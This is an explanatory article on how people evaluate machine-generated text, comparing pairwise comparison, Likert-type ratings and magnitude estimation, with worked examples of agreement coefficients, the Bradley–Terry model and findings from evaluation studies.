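# Pairwise comparison, Likert ratings and magnitude estimation in human evaluation of generated text

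## Three ways of asking people to judge a text, and how agreement is measured

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, such as weather forecasts, summaries, translations, and now the stories and chat answers of large language models. To find out whether one system writes better than another, researchers often ask people to judge the output, using three main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and says which is better. In a Likert-type rating, the judge scores one text on a short scale, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In magnitude estimation, the judge compares a text with a reference text and can give it any positive number, so that a text twice as good as the reference gets twice its number. The choice of format can change how much judges agree, which biases affect their judgments, and sometimes which system is rated best.

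### Why researchers still ask people

Computers can also score text, far more cheaply than people can. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU, measure how many words and word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference. *How to do human evaluation*, an introduction to user studies, gives an example of how this fails. Against the reference "The boy walked his dog yesterday", the candidates "the boy walked his pet yesterday" and "the boy ate his dog yesterday" get the same BLEU-2 score, because each shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs with the reference. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended and allow more good answers. Reiter (2026) adds in *NLG Evaluation* that language models now sometimes write better than the humans who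 wrote the references, in which case closeness to the reference is the wrong goal.

Automated judges, meaning language models that grade text, need no reference text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences and found automated judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Automated judges still have to be checked against human judgments, but only 37% of the papers that used one reported doing so. Where researchers made the comparison, the two matched moderately well on overall quality but poorly on narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, for which median correlations were near or below 0.4.

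Studies disagree on whether human evaluation is declining. Yang and colleagues report a drop for 2025, but Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, found no significant trend over the past decade. They searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of each year's papers since 2018. The two studies cover different conferences and tasks, and the 2025 drop is only just significant once Yang and colleagues adjust for task and venue. Both studies also find that many researchers use people and automated judges together. In Schmidtová and colleagues' data, 61% of the papers that used a language model as judge also had a human evaluation.

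### Two texts and one judge

Suppose the task is to write two sentences about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and two systems produce these:

Text A: "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk, as he had for forty years. Nobody had told the moths that he was leaving."

Text B: "The keeper was very sad because it was his last night. He had worked at the lighthouse for a long time and now it was over."

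In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two texts side by side and picks the one they prefer. The result shows only which text the judge preferred, so a researcher cannot tell whether the judge thought both were good or both were bad. Some studies add a tie option for judges who prefer neither text, or measure the strength of the preference, for example by offering "slightly better" and "much better" as answers.

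For a Likert-type rating, Ines sees one text at a time and answers a question such as "How good is this story?" on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). She gives text A a 4 and text B a 2. If she thinks A deserves a score between 4 and 5, she has to round.

Magnitude estimation needs a third text as the reference, such as "The keeper climbed the stairs and switched on the lamp. In the morning a machine would take over." The researcher assigns it the number 100. Ines gives A 150 and B 50, meaning that she judges A to be three times as good as B. The scale has no upper limit, so she can give 400 to the next story if it is much better. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation (2017)* describes a freer version, in which judges choose their own scale and compare every item with a fixed "modulus", the older term for the reference.

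Magnitude estimation is easy to confuse with the visual analogue scale because both produce fine-grained numbers. A visual analogue scale is a line with labelled ends on which the judge marks a point. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, used a line without ticks that mapped to 0 to 100, with the pointer starting in the middle. In one of their tasks, a frowning face marked one end and a smiling face the other. Ines might put A at 74 and B at 31 on such a line, but that does not make A 2.4 times as good, because the line has fixed ends, there is no reference text, and nobody asked her to keep her answers in proportion.

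The term "Likert scale" is often misapplied to a single 1-to-5 question, which is at most one item of such a scale. Spector (1992), in *Summated rating scale construction*, describes the technique usually credited to Rensis Likert, who published it in 1932, as a set of statements whose scores the researcher adds up. A Likert scale for stories might consist of "This story held my attention", "The second sentence followed from the first" and "I would read more by this writer", each with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ines answers 4, 4 and 5 for A, a total of 13 out of 15, and 2, 4 and 1 for B, a total of 7. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers and found 37 that used Likert scales. Only one of the 37 summed the items; the rest analysed each item alone. Ratings analysed this way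 are more accurately called "Likert-type ratings".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio data

What a researcher may do with Ines's numbers depends on what the numbers mean. The usual vocabulary comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who proposed it in the 1940s. Ordinal data give an order and no distances. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reprints Stevens's classification, has the hardness of minerals as an example. Interval data have equal steps but no true zero, like temperature in Celsius: the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratio data have a true zero as well, like length, so "twice as much" makes sense. In Stevens's scheme the median suits ordinal data, the arithmetic mean needs interval data, and the geometric mean needs ratio data. (He had a fourth level, nominal, for labels with no order at all.)

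| Format | What Ines records | Level the format claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A over B | Ordinal |
| Likert-type rating | A 4, B 2 | Ordinal, though most researchers treat it as interval |
| True Likert scale | A 13, B 7 | Interval, if the steps on each item are equal |
| Visual analogue scale | A 74, B 31 | Interval |
| Magnitude estimation | A 150, B 50 | Ratio |

Judges may not behave as these claims assume. Ines, for example, may write 150 to mean "clearly better than the reference" without thinking about proportion. A researcher can also reach a higher level of measurement by calculation. The Bradley–Terry model does this by estimating one strength score per system from many pairwise wins and losses.

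The distinction can affect which system has the higher mean. Suppose system X gets the ratings 3, 3, 3 and system Y gets 2, 2, 4. X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. Now relabel the top two categories, so that "good" counts as 6 instead of 4 and "very good" counts as 7. The order of the categories is unchanged, and order is all an ordinal scale defines, but Y now has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3. The medians are still 3 for X and 2 for Y. If X has at least as large a share of ratings as Y at or above every point of the scale, no relabelling that keeps the order can put Y ahead. The means can switch order when one system is steady and the other mixes poor texts with excellent ones, which is quite a natural pattern for story generators.

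Most researchers take the mean regardless. Of the 85 papers with rating or Likert scales that Amidei and colleagues reviewed, 68 treated the data as interval, and three of those gave a reason. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) justifies the practice by citing methodologists who consider means and the tests built on them "perfectly appropriate" for Likert-type scales. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that averaging assumes each judge perceives equal distances between the points, which nobody can verify. Researchers have also long disputed Stevens's scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. The levels are more useful for showing which conclusions rest on an assumption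 than for ruling out calculations.

### What a good measurement has to do

Researchers often compare formats on four properties. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different judges agree when they score or rank the same texts. Self-consistency is how closely one judge's judgments of the same texts match on two occasions. Validity is how well the measurement captures the intended quality, and sensitivity is how many real differences between systems it detects.

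Belz and Kow measured all four, although their systems date from before 2011 and produced only short weather forecasts and descriptions of pictures. In one experiment, 22 university staff each rated 22 forecasts from ten systems and from human writers on a seven-point scale. Agreement between judges on clarity, by a coefficient explained below, was about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same people later repeated the task, and their new clarity scores correlated at 0.66 with their old ones. The ten systems and the human writers make 11 sources, which form 55 possible pairs. Sensitivity is the number of pairs with a statistically significant difference in ratings, which was 24 for clarity.

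Validity is hard to measure because there is seldom an independent standard of how good a text is. Nobody has one for whether a story is moving, for example. Belz and Kow had one for the picture descriptions, because separate participants read each description and tried to pick out the right picture. Systems whose descriptions were rated higher for adequacy, meaning how clearly they identified the picture, also led readers to the right picture more often, with a correlation of 0.91 on the seven-point scale. For fluency ratings, the correlation with readers' success was only 0.3 to 0.5. A rating in any format can therefore be valid for one purpose and weak for another.

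Sensitivity depends on the amount of data as well as the format. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility (2020)* examined 117 Likert-type comparisons from a 2019 conference, each between a new model and its best rival, and 69% of them used 100 texts or fewer. That may be too few to distinguish systems of similar quality. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation takes 10,000 perfect judgments.

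### How to put a number on agreement

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between texts and not from judges or noise. Imagine that every judge scores every text. Each score reflects the quality of the text, the general severity of the judge, and leftover noise. Let V stand for the variance that each of these contributes. The ICC then comes in two versions:

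ICC for consistency = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(noise))

ICC for absolute agreement = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(judges) + V(noise))

A small example shows the difference. Ines and a second judge, Tomas, rate four texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Tomas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The two judges order the texts identically, but Tomas scores each one a point lower. The average scores of the texts are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.67. The judges' means, 3.5 and 2.5, have a variance of 0.5. Noise is zero because the gap between the judges never changes. If there were noise, the estimates of the other two variances would need to be corrected for it. The ICC for consistency is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77.

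Which version matters depends on who rates what. If Ines and Tomas both rate texts from every system, his harshness lowers all the systems' scores alike and doesn't change their ranking. If Ines rates only system X and Tomas only system Y, X gains a point over Y just because Tomas is harsher. Readers of published figures should also keep in mind that V(texts) is in the numerator, so the same judges, making the same errors, get a lower ICC on texts of similar quality than on texts that range from gibberish to polished prose.

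Kendall's W applies to orderings. Each of m judges ranks n texts, and the researcher adds up the ranks that each text received. If the judges agree, these rank sums lie far apart; if they rank at random, the sums bunch together. With S as the sum of squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean, and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W ranges from 0 to 1. It is 1 for Ines and Tomas because differences in severity don't affect it. Belz and Kow's figure of 0.50 is a value of W.

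Kappa suits categories, including the choice between A and B. It corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is for two judges and Fleiss's kappa is for more. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The correction for chance is large in pairwise comparison. Two judges who each choose A half the time will agree on half the pairs by chance, so agreement on 75% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.5. In the ratings above, Ines and Tomas agree perfectly about which texts are better but never choose the same category for the same text, so their unweighted kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance.

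Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of judges and missing scores. The researcher chooses how to measure the size of a disagreement, such as treating all mismatches equally for categories or using squared distance for interval data. With squared distances, Ines and Tomas have an alpha of 0.71. The same eight scores have now produced agreement values of 1, 0.77, 0.71 and −0.23, all correctly calculated, depending on how agreement is measured. A report of "good agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the coefficient, and a coefficient from one format can't fairly be compared with a different coefficient from another.

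In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences and found that only 12.5% of those with a human evaluation reported agreement. The reported values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. They recommend giving the raw percentage of agreement alongside any chance-corrected figure, because everyone can interpret the raw percentage.

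Such low figures describe single judges, and researchers rarely rely on a single judge. They average. If R is the reliability of one judge's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over k judges:

Reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.4, four judges (the median number in van der Lee and colleagues' survey) give a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2 = 0.73, and ten judges give 0.87. Averages were also much steadier than individual scores in Belz and Kow's repeated experiment, where individual clarity scores correlated at only 0.66 across the two occasions, while the systems' average scores, each based on 44 ratings, correlated at 0.995.

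The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Averaging their ratings reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If every judge favors long texts, adding judges makes the average rating more reliable but leaves it biased toward length.

### How common each format is

Ratings have dominated for most of the past two decades. The figure researchers quote most comes from *Human evaluation of automatically generated text (2021)*, which found that 82 of 147 studies (56%) used Likert scales. Chris van der Lee led both that survey and the 2019 one, which gives a more detailed count for papers from 2018. Five-point ratings appear 14 times, preference judgments 10 times, and a rank-based form of magnitude estimation 5 times, each time in a paper for a shared task, where many teams work on one problem under common rules. *Human Evaluation of Creative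 NLG Systems (2021)* found the same pattern for creative text, with numerical scales most common and preference judgments second.

In the most recent large count, from June 2026, Schmidtová and colleagues examined 8,894 papers with a human evaluation, going back decades. They detected Likert-type ratings in 19.0%, post-editing (where people correct the machine's text) in 15.8%, sorting into categories in 13.9%, and ranking or pairwise comparison in 13.2%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because keyword searches miss papers with unusual wording. Their collection also includes many papers on machine translation, where post-editing was long popular. The 19.0% therefore does not show that the use of ratings has collapsed since the 2021 survey. By the same method, the share of papers with a human evaluation that used Likert-type ratings rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 28.7% in 2025.

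Despite that rise, Reiter observes that such ratings seem to work less well on the fluent output of language models, especially when the judges are crowdworkers, some of whom may use a language model to do the rating. He sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific errors in a text. Research on stories uses several formats. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding (2026)* lists a pairwise study in which one system won 75% of its comparisons, a set of 1,056 stories that crowdworkers rated on six five-point scales, and a study in which readers ranked alternative endings. That list does not include magnitude estimation, and neither do the methods for which Schmidtová and colleagues give figures.

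## The case for pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison fits the question researchers usually have, such as whether a new story generator writes better than the old one. A score of 3.7 means little until someone compares it with another score. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, call the aim of such evaluations "inherently relative". Vilar, Leusch and colleagues (2007), in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons*, write that scores from two separate evaluations are not comparable, so a researcher who gives up absolute scores loses little.

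To give text A a 4, Ines needs a private standard for what a 4 is, and she has to apply it consistently from the first text to the last. To choose between A and B, she only has to compare the two texts in front of her. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how consistently people rate. Crowdworkers rated words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and 180 of the terms came up a second time, a few minutes to a few days later. In 37% of cases the worker gave the same term a different rating, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

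A judge comparing pairs also needs fewer instructions. Vilar and colleagues left "best" undefined so that judges would not have to separate fluency from accuracy. The judges said afterwards that they had mostly picked the translation that kept more of the original's information. The drawback is that the researcher learns only later, if at all, which quality the judges were comparing.

### What cancels in a comparison

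Suppose that a score is the sum of the text's quality q, the judge's own offset b (how generous or harsh she is) and random noise u. When Ines scores both texts,

score of A = q(A) + b + u(A)

score of B = q(B) + b + u(B)

difference = q(A) − q(B) + u(A) − u(B)

A rater's harshness cancels out when the same rater compares two texts. Tomas rates a point lower than Ines, giving A 3 and B 1 where she gives them 4 and 2, but both put A two points ahead.

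The offset also cancels when one judge rates both texts and the researcher subtracts one score from the other, so this algebra is a reason to have every judge see every system, which a rating study can do too. A direct choice has two further advantages. First, Ines's offset may drift between a text she rates in the morning and one she rates in the afternoon, whereas she judges a pair at one sitting. Second, a choice is unaffected by some distortions that subtraction doesn't remove. If Tomas spreads his scores twice as widely as Ines, the differences between their scores no longer match, but they still choose the same text. Any other advantage depends on whether people's judgments are less noisy when they compare.

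Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two methods on seven tasks, each given to 100 crowdworkers. Some workers gave a number for each item, while others only said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparisons did better in all seven tasks. When the question was which of two pairs of cities lay farther apart, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from estimated distances. The gap was narrower in the tasks with text. When the question was which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes, 40% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from counts. Product taglines have no correct rating, so the figures for them are rates of disagreement, 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for those derived from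 ratings.

These results suggest that scores are not necessarily more informative than comparisons, even though scores can be converted into comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the conversion assumes scores and direct comparisons have the same kind of noise, which the experiments contradict. People apparently do not compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads.

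Still, a plain choice records only "left" or "right", while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out when lower noise makes up for this loss of detail. With d items, n judgments and noise of variance σ², scoring gives a mean squared error of dσ²/n per item. The error from comparing also scales with d/n, but it depends on the noise in the comparisons and on a multiplier that they could pin down only within wide bounds. Comparison therefore has the lower error only when its noise is low enough. To check this, they advise running a small pilot on items whose true values are known, which is hard to do for stories.

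### From wins to scores

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, which converts choices into distances. In Thurstone's account, a text does not make the same impression every time. Its impressions vary around an average, following a normal distribution, and the judge picks whichever text makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version all texts have the same spread σ and their impressions vary independently, so that

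P(A beats B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If A is better than B by one σ, judges pick A 76% of the time. A researcher can run this backwards and infer from 76% wins that the gap is one σ. The method needs some disagreement to work with. If A wins every time, the gap could be any size above a certain minimum.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a close relative in 1952, and most researchers now use theirs because the algebra is easier. Ines picks A when q(A) + u(A) is larger than q(B) + u(B), which is the same as saying that u(B) − u(A) is smaller than q(A) − q(B). Assume that this difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has slightly heavier tails. The chance that a logistic variable falls below x is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so

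P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B))))

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(q(A)), and writing p for exp(q), gives the usual form:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The odds that A beats B are then p(A) to p(B), where p is the "strength" of a text, or of a system if the researcher pools all of its texts.

Take three systems, X, Y and Z, with 100 comparisons for each pair and no ties:

| Pair | Observed wins | Wins under the fitted model |
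|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60–40 | 59–41 |
| Y against Z | 70–30 | 69–31 |
| X against Z | 75–25 | 76–24 |

No set of strengths reproduces the observed wins exactly. X has odds of 1.5 against Y, and Y has odds of 2.33 against Z, so X should have odds of 3.5 against Z, but the observed odds are 3. The standard maximum likelihood fit finds the strengths at which each system's expected wins equal its actual total, which is 135 for X, 110 for Y and 55 for Z. Only the ratios of strengths matter, so Z can be set to 1, which gives 2.22 for Y and 3.18 for X. As a check, X's expected wins are 100 × 3.18/5.40 + 100 × 3.18/4.18, or 59 + 76 = 135.

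Taking logarithms returns these strengths to the scale of q, where Z is at 0, Y at 0.80 and X at 1.16. Y's lead over Z is more than twice X's lead over Y, a difference that isn't visible in a ranking alone. X's strength of 3.18 means that judges prefer X's text about three times for every time they prefer Z's, not that X writes three times as well as Z.

The model also gives each system a single strength score. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in 60% of comparisons, all three get the same score, and the model wrongly predicts a 50-50 split for every pair. Such a cycle could arise if one system has the best plots, another the best sentences and the third the best jokes.

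A plain choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that a system can win most of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather not use, if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, produced this effect with automatic metrics in place of judges. They added long random strings to 5% of some systems' outputs. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom under two metrics that count edits, while the Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed. One remedy is to record the strength of each preference as well as the choice.

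### Three matched experiments

Belz and Kow did record preference strength. They ran three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one group of judges rated texts one at a time, and another group saw texts from the same systems two at a time and moved a slider toward the one they preferred, further for a stronger preference. The slider showed no numbers, and judges had to tick a box to leave it in the middle.

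The first pair used openings of Wikipedia biographies in which systems had chosen how to refer to people, for instance by full name or as "he". Ten judges rated the openings from 1 to 5, and ten others compared each version with the human-written original. In the second pair, the 22 university staff rated weather forecasts on a seven-point scale, and 22 students compared them. The third pair used phrases such as "the small blue fan", meant to pick out one picture among seven. Eight students rated the phrases, and 28 compared them.

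Each cell in the table gives the rating result, then the comparison result. The judge effect is an F ratio, which compares the variation between judges' average scores with the variation within each judge's scores. It is near 1 if the judges do not differ. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Texts and criterion | Judgments | Significant differences | Kendall's W | Judge effect |
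|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 → 300 | 19 → 26 of 45 | 0.54 → 0.72 | 4.0* → 1.2 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 → 300 | 27 → 24 of 45 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.6 → 4.1* |
| Forecasts, clarity | 484 → 1,210 | 24 → 34 of 55 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 4.8* → 0.8 |
| Forecasts, readability | 484 → 1,210 | 23 → 32 of 55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 4.8* → 1.1 |
| Pictures, clarity | 896 → 3,136 | 7 → 19 of 28 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 13.1* → 1.3 |
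| Pictures, fluency | 896 → 3,136 | 15 → 22 of 28 | 0.68 → 0.65 | 17.5* → 1.6* |

When judges assessed clarity, comparison did better on every measure. Self-consistency, which Belz and Kow could measure only for the Wikipedia texts, rose from 0.53 to 0.69. They suspect that judges find it hard to assess the clarity of a text on its own. For fluency and readability, comparison barely improved agreement, and it did worse on every measure for the Wikipedia texts.

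The most striking column is weaker evidence for pairwise comparison because most of the experiments collected more comparisons than ratings. The forecast experiments had 2.5 times as many and the picture experiments 3.5 times as many, and each comparison also involves two systems. More data reveals more significant differences in any format. Only the Wikipedia experiments collected equal numbers, and in those, switching from ratings to comparisons gained seven significant differences on clarity and lost three on fluency.

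Belz and Kow also conclude that differences between systems explain more of the variation in the comparison scores than in the ratings. They infer this from F ratios, which grow with the number of observations. For the clarity of forecasts, the F ratio for systems rises from 23.5 with ratings to 45.1 with comparisons, yet those figures imply that the share of variation due to systems falls from 33% to 19%. Part of that fall is an artifact of treating the quality of a system's opponent as noise, but the published ratios do not establish an increase.

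The judge effect does nearly vanish in pairwise comparison, but largely because of the format itself. If Tomas is harsh on both texts, his harshness doesn't move the slider toward either one. The drop from 13.1 to 1.3 is expected from this cancellation, so it is little evidence that he perceives quality more accurately. Kendall's W is better evidence because it ignores severity in both formats. Among the comparisons, a strong judge effect appeared only for Wikipedia fluency, where every system was compared with the same human-written text. A judge who habitually pushes the slider far toward the human text there lowers every system's score, so a kind of severity can return.

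The experiments are often cited in this debate, but their formats also differ from the ones being debated. None of them asked judges simply to choose between A and B, so they support graded comparison. In the picture experiment, the ratings came from a visual analogue scale, which also produced the largest judge effects in the study.

### Rankings, best and worst, and paintings

In Vilar and colleagues' machine translation study, two judges who compared the same pair of translations picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In another 30% of cases, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When two judges rated the same translation for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), nearly a third of their ratings differed by two points or more on a five-point scale. However, a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice among three outcomes.

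*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared ranking with rating on a scale. Judges, mostly researchers and volunteers, saw up to five translations of a sentence at once. They either scored each one from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy or ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Kappa between judges was 0.25 for fluency, 0.23 for adequacy and 0.37 for ranking. Reducing the scores to "better, equal or worse", so that all formats had three outcomes, raised kappa to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, still below ranking. Judges who repeated a task were also more consistent when ranking (0.62, against 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy).

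Since the scoring screens also showed several translations, the advantage of ranking must come from the question, not the side-by-side display. The two can be separated, as in RankME, which shows several texts on one screen but asks for a magnitude for each. Callison-Burch and colleagues also report that ranking was faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence against 26 for scoring. But the 26 seconds covered two scores, one for fluency and one for adequacy, so a single score took about 13. The judges agreed most, with a kappa of 0.54, when they ranked translations of short phrases, and shortening the text raised agreement more than switching from scoring to ranking did.

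Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons from each screen. The judge sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If the judge picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. An item's score is the percentage of its appearances in which judges picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst.

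Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 best-worst scaling responses and as many nine-point ratings for 3,207 words and phrases. To test reliability, they repeatedly split each set of responses in half at random, scored the terms from each half and correlated the results. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the responses that ratings needed. The gap was widest for awkward items such as positive phrases with a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

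One response in best-worst scaling covers four items and requires two decisions, so equal numbers of responses do not mean equal work. The difference hardly matters for words, which people read at a glance, but it matters for stories, because Ines would have to read all four and keep them in mind before answering.

All of these studies measure consistency. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016) came closer to measuring validity by asking people whether the result matched their taste. Six hundred crowdworkers rated ten famous paintings with one to five stars, scored them with any positive whole number, and chose between them in all 45 possible pairs. Each worker then saw the three rankings their answers implied, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each one reflected their preferences. The pairwise ranking did best for 243 workers, the star ranking for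 107 and the magnitude ranking for 98, with ties among the rest. Workers tended to favor the format they had used last, but pairwise comparison led in all six orders of the formats.

The study's design favored pairwise comparison, though. The pairwise ranking drew on 45 answers and the others on ten each, and a worker cannot fully rank ten paintings with only five star levels. The magnitude format had no reference painting, and many workers complained of having to remember their earlier numbers. Pairwise comparison took the most time overall, although each magnitude judgment took longer than a single pairwise choice or star rating.

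### Judging only some of the pairs

The standard objection to pairwise comparison is that it requires too many judgments. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems and 1,225 for fifty, and each pair must be compared on many texts.

Vilar and colleagues reply that ranking systems is a sorting problem. If judges prefer X to Y and Y to Z, nobody needs to compare X with Z. An efficient sorting algorithm ranks five systems with seven comparisons instead of ten, and nine systems with 19 instead of 36. But a sort treats every result as final. In Vilar and colleagues' own trial of five systems, with 700 judgments per comparison, one comparison ended 250 to 247 and another 226 to 209. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each determined the order of two systems.

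The Bradley–Terry model can work with fewer comparisons because it combines all the results. Shah and colleagues note that it needs only a chain of comparisons connecting every system to every other. Researchers can therefore judge a random sample of pairs. Theory suggests that for n systems, a number of comparisons proportional to n log n can be enough, and Levtsov and Ustalov used that rule to set their sample sizes.

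TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rank video game players, also helps to choose the pairs. It keeps an estimate of each system's skill and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. After each comparison, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls. The change is larger when the result is surprising or the estimate is uncertain, and the uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. The researcher can then spend most judgments on systems with similar estimates, since another lopsided win would add little information. The organizers of WMT, the annual machine translation competition that grew out of the workshop Callison-Burch and colleagues evaluated, adopted TrueSkill in 2014 and needed fewer judgments.

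Sampling solves the problem of cost, but researchers must still choose a ranking method, and that choice can affect the results. In 2012 the WMT organizers published five different rankings of the English–German systems. By 2017 WMT had moved to scoring single translations from 0 to 100, partly because relative rankings do not show how good the best system is. Since 2021 it has used professional translators who mark and classify each error.

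### Side-by-side judging of recent translations

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested comparison against that newer method, with systems that included GPT-4. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two on a five-point scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers reduced every result to "better, equal or worse" before calculating Krippendorff's alpha.

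| Language pair | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing between translations without marking errors barely improved agreement. The clearest gain came from marking errors in two translations seen together. When both translations contained the same error, translators working from Chinese marked its location consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. From English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

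The case for the choice-only format is stronger on cost. Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and the two methods favored the same system in nine of the ten pairs tested. In the tenth, the choice-only preference was not statistically significant. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had deliberately matched systems of similar quality. Translators who only chose between translations also declared more ties, and what a tie means is open to dispute.

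The translators did the single-translation work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had already seen the texts once, so familiarity may account for some of the small gains in agreement. No group gave a simple overall rating, so the study compares choosing with detailed error marking and does not show whether choosing works better than Likert-type ratings.

Much higher agreement is possible. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare translations into Chinese for faithfulness, fluency, style and overall quality, with ties allowed, after several pilot rounds to refine the guidelines. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.81. Gao, Yang and colleagues believe the judges agreed so well because comparing on a stated criterion is simpler than assigning a score. But one of the six systems was clearly weaker than the rest, which makes some pairs easy to judge,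 and nobody in the study scored translations individually.

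## The case for magnitude estimation and continuous scales

A plain choice between two texts doesn't show how much better the winner was, and a rating from 1 to 5 forces the judge to round. Magnitude estimation and sliders address both problems by giving the judge more numbers to choose from. Supporters of magnitude estimation have also claimed that judges use those numbers in proportion, so that 200 means twice as good as 100. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the method produces usable scores.

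### From loudness to sentences

S. S. Stevens, who proposed the levels of measurement, also developed magnitude estimation, as a way to measure sensations. A listener hears a reference tone, gives it a number, and then gives other tones numbers in proportion to their loudness. For many senses the answers follow a power law:

perceived magnitude = k × (physical intensity)^a

For loudness, a is roughly 0.3, so a tone needs about ten times the power to sound twice as loud. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this curve into a straight line with slope a.

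Stevens suggested in 1975 that magnitude estimation could work outside perception, and social scientists soon used it to measure qualities such as the prestige of a job. Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace brought it to linguistics in *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability* (1996), where they used it to measure how good a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Linguists had mostly relied on their own intuitions and sorted sentences into acceptable and unacceptable. Bard and her colleagues wanted controlled experiments and finer judgments, so they let speakers choose their own numbers to rate sentences. They used these ratings to detect small effects, such as how the class of an Italian verb influences which auxiliary it takes.

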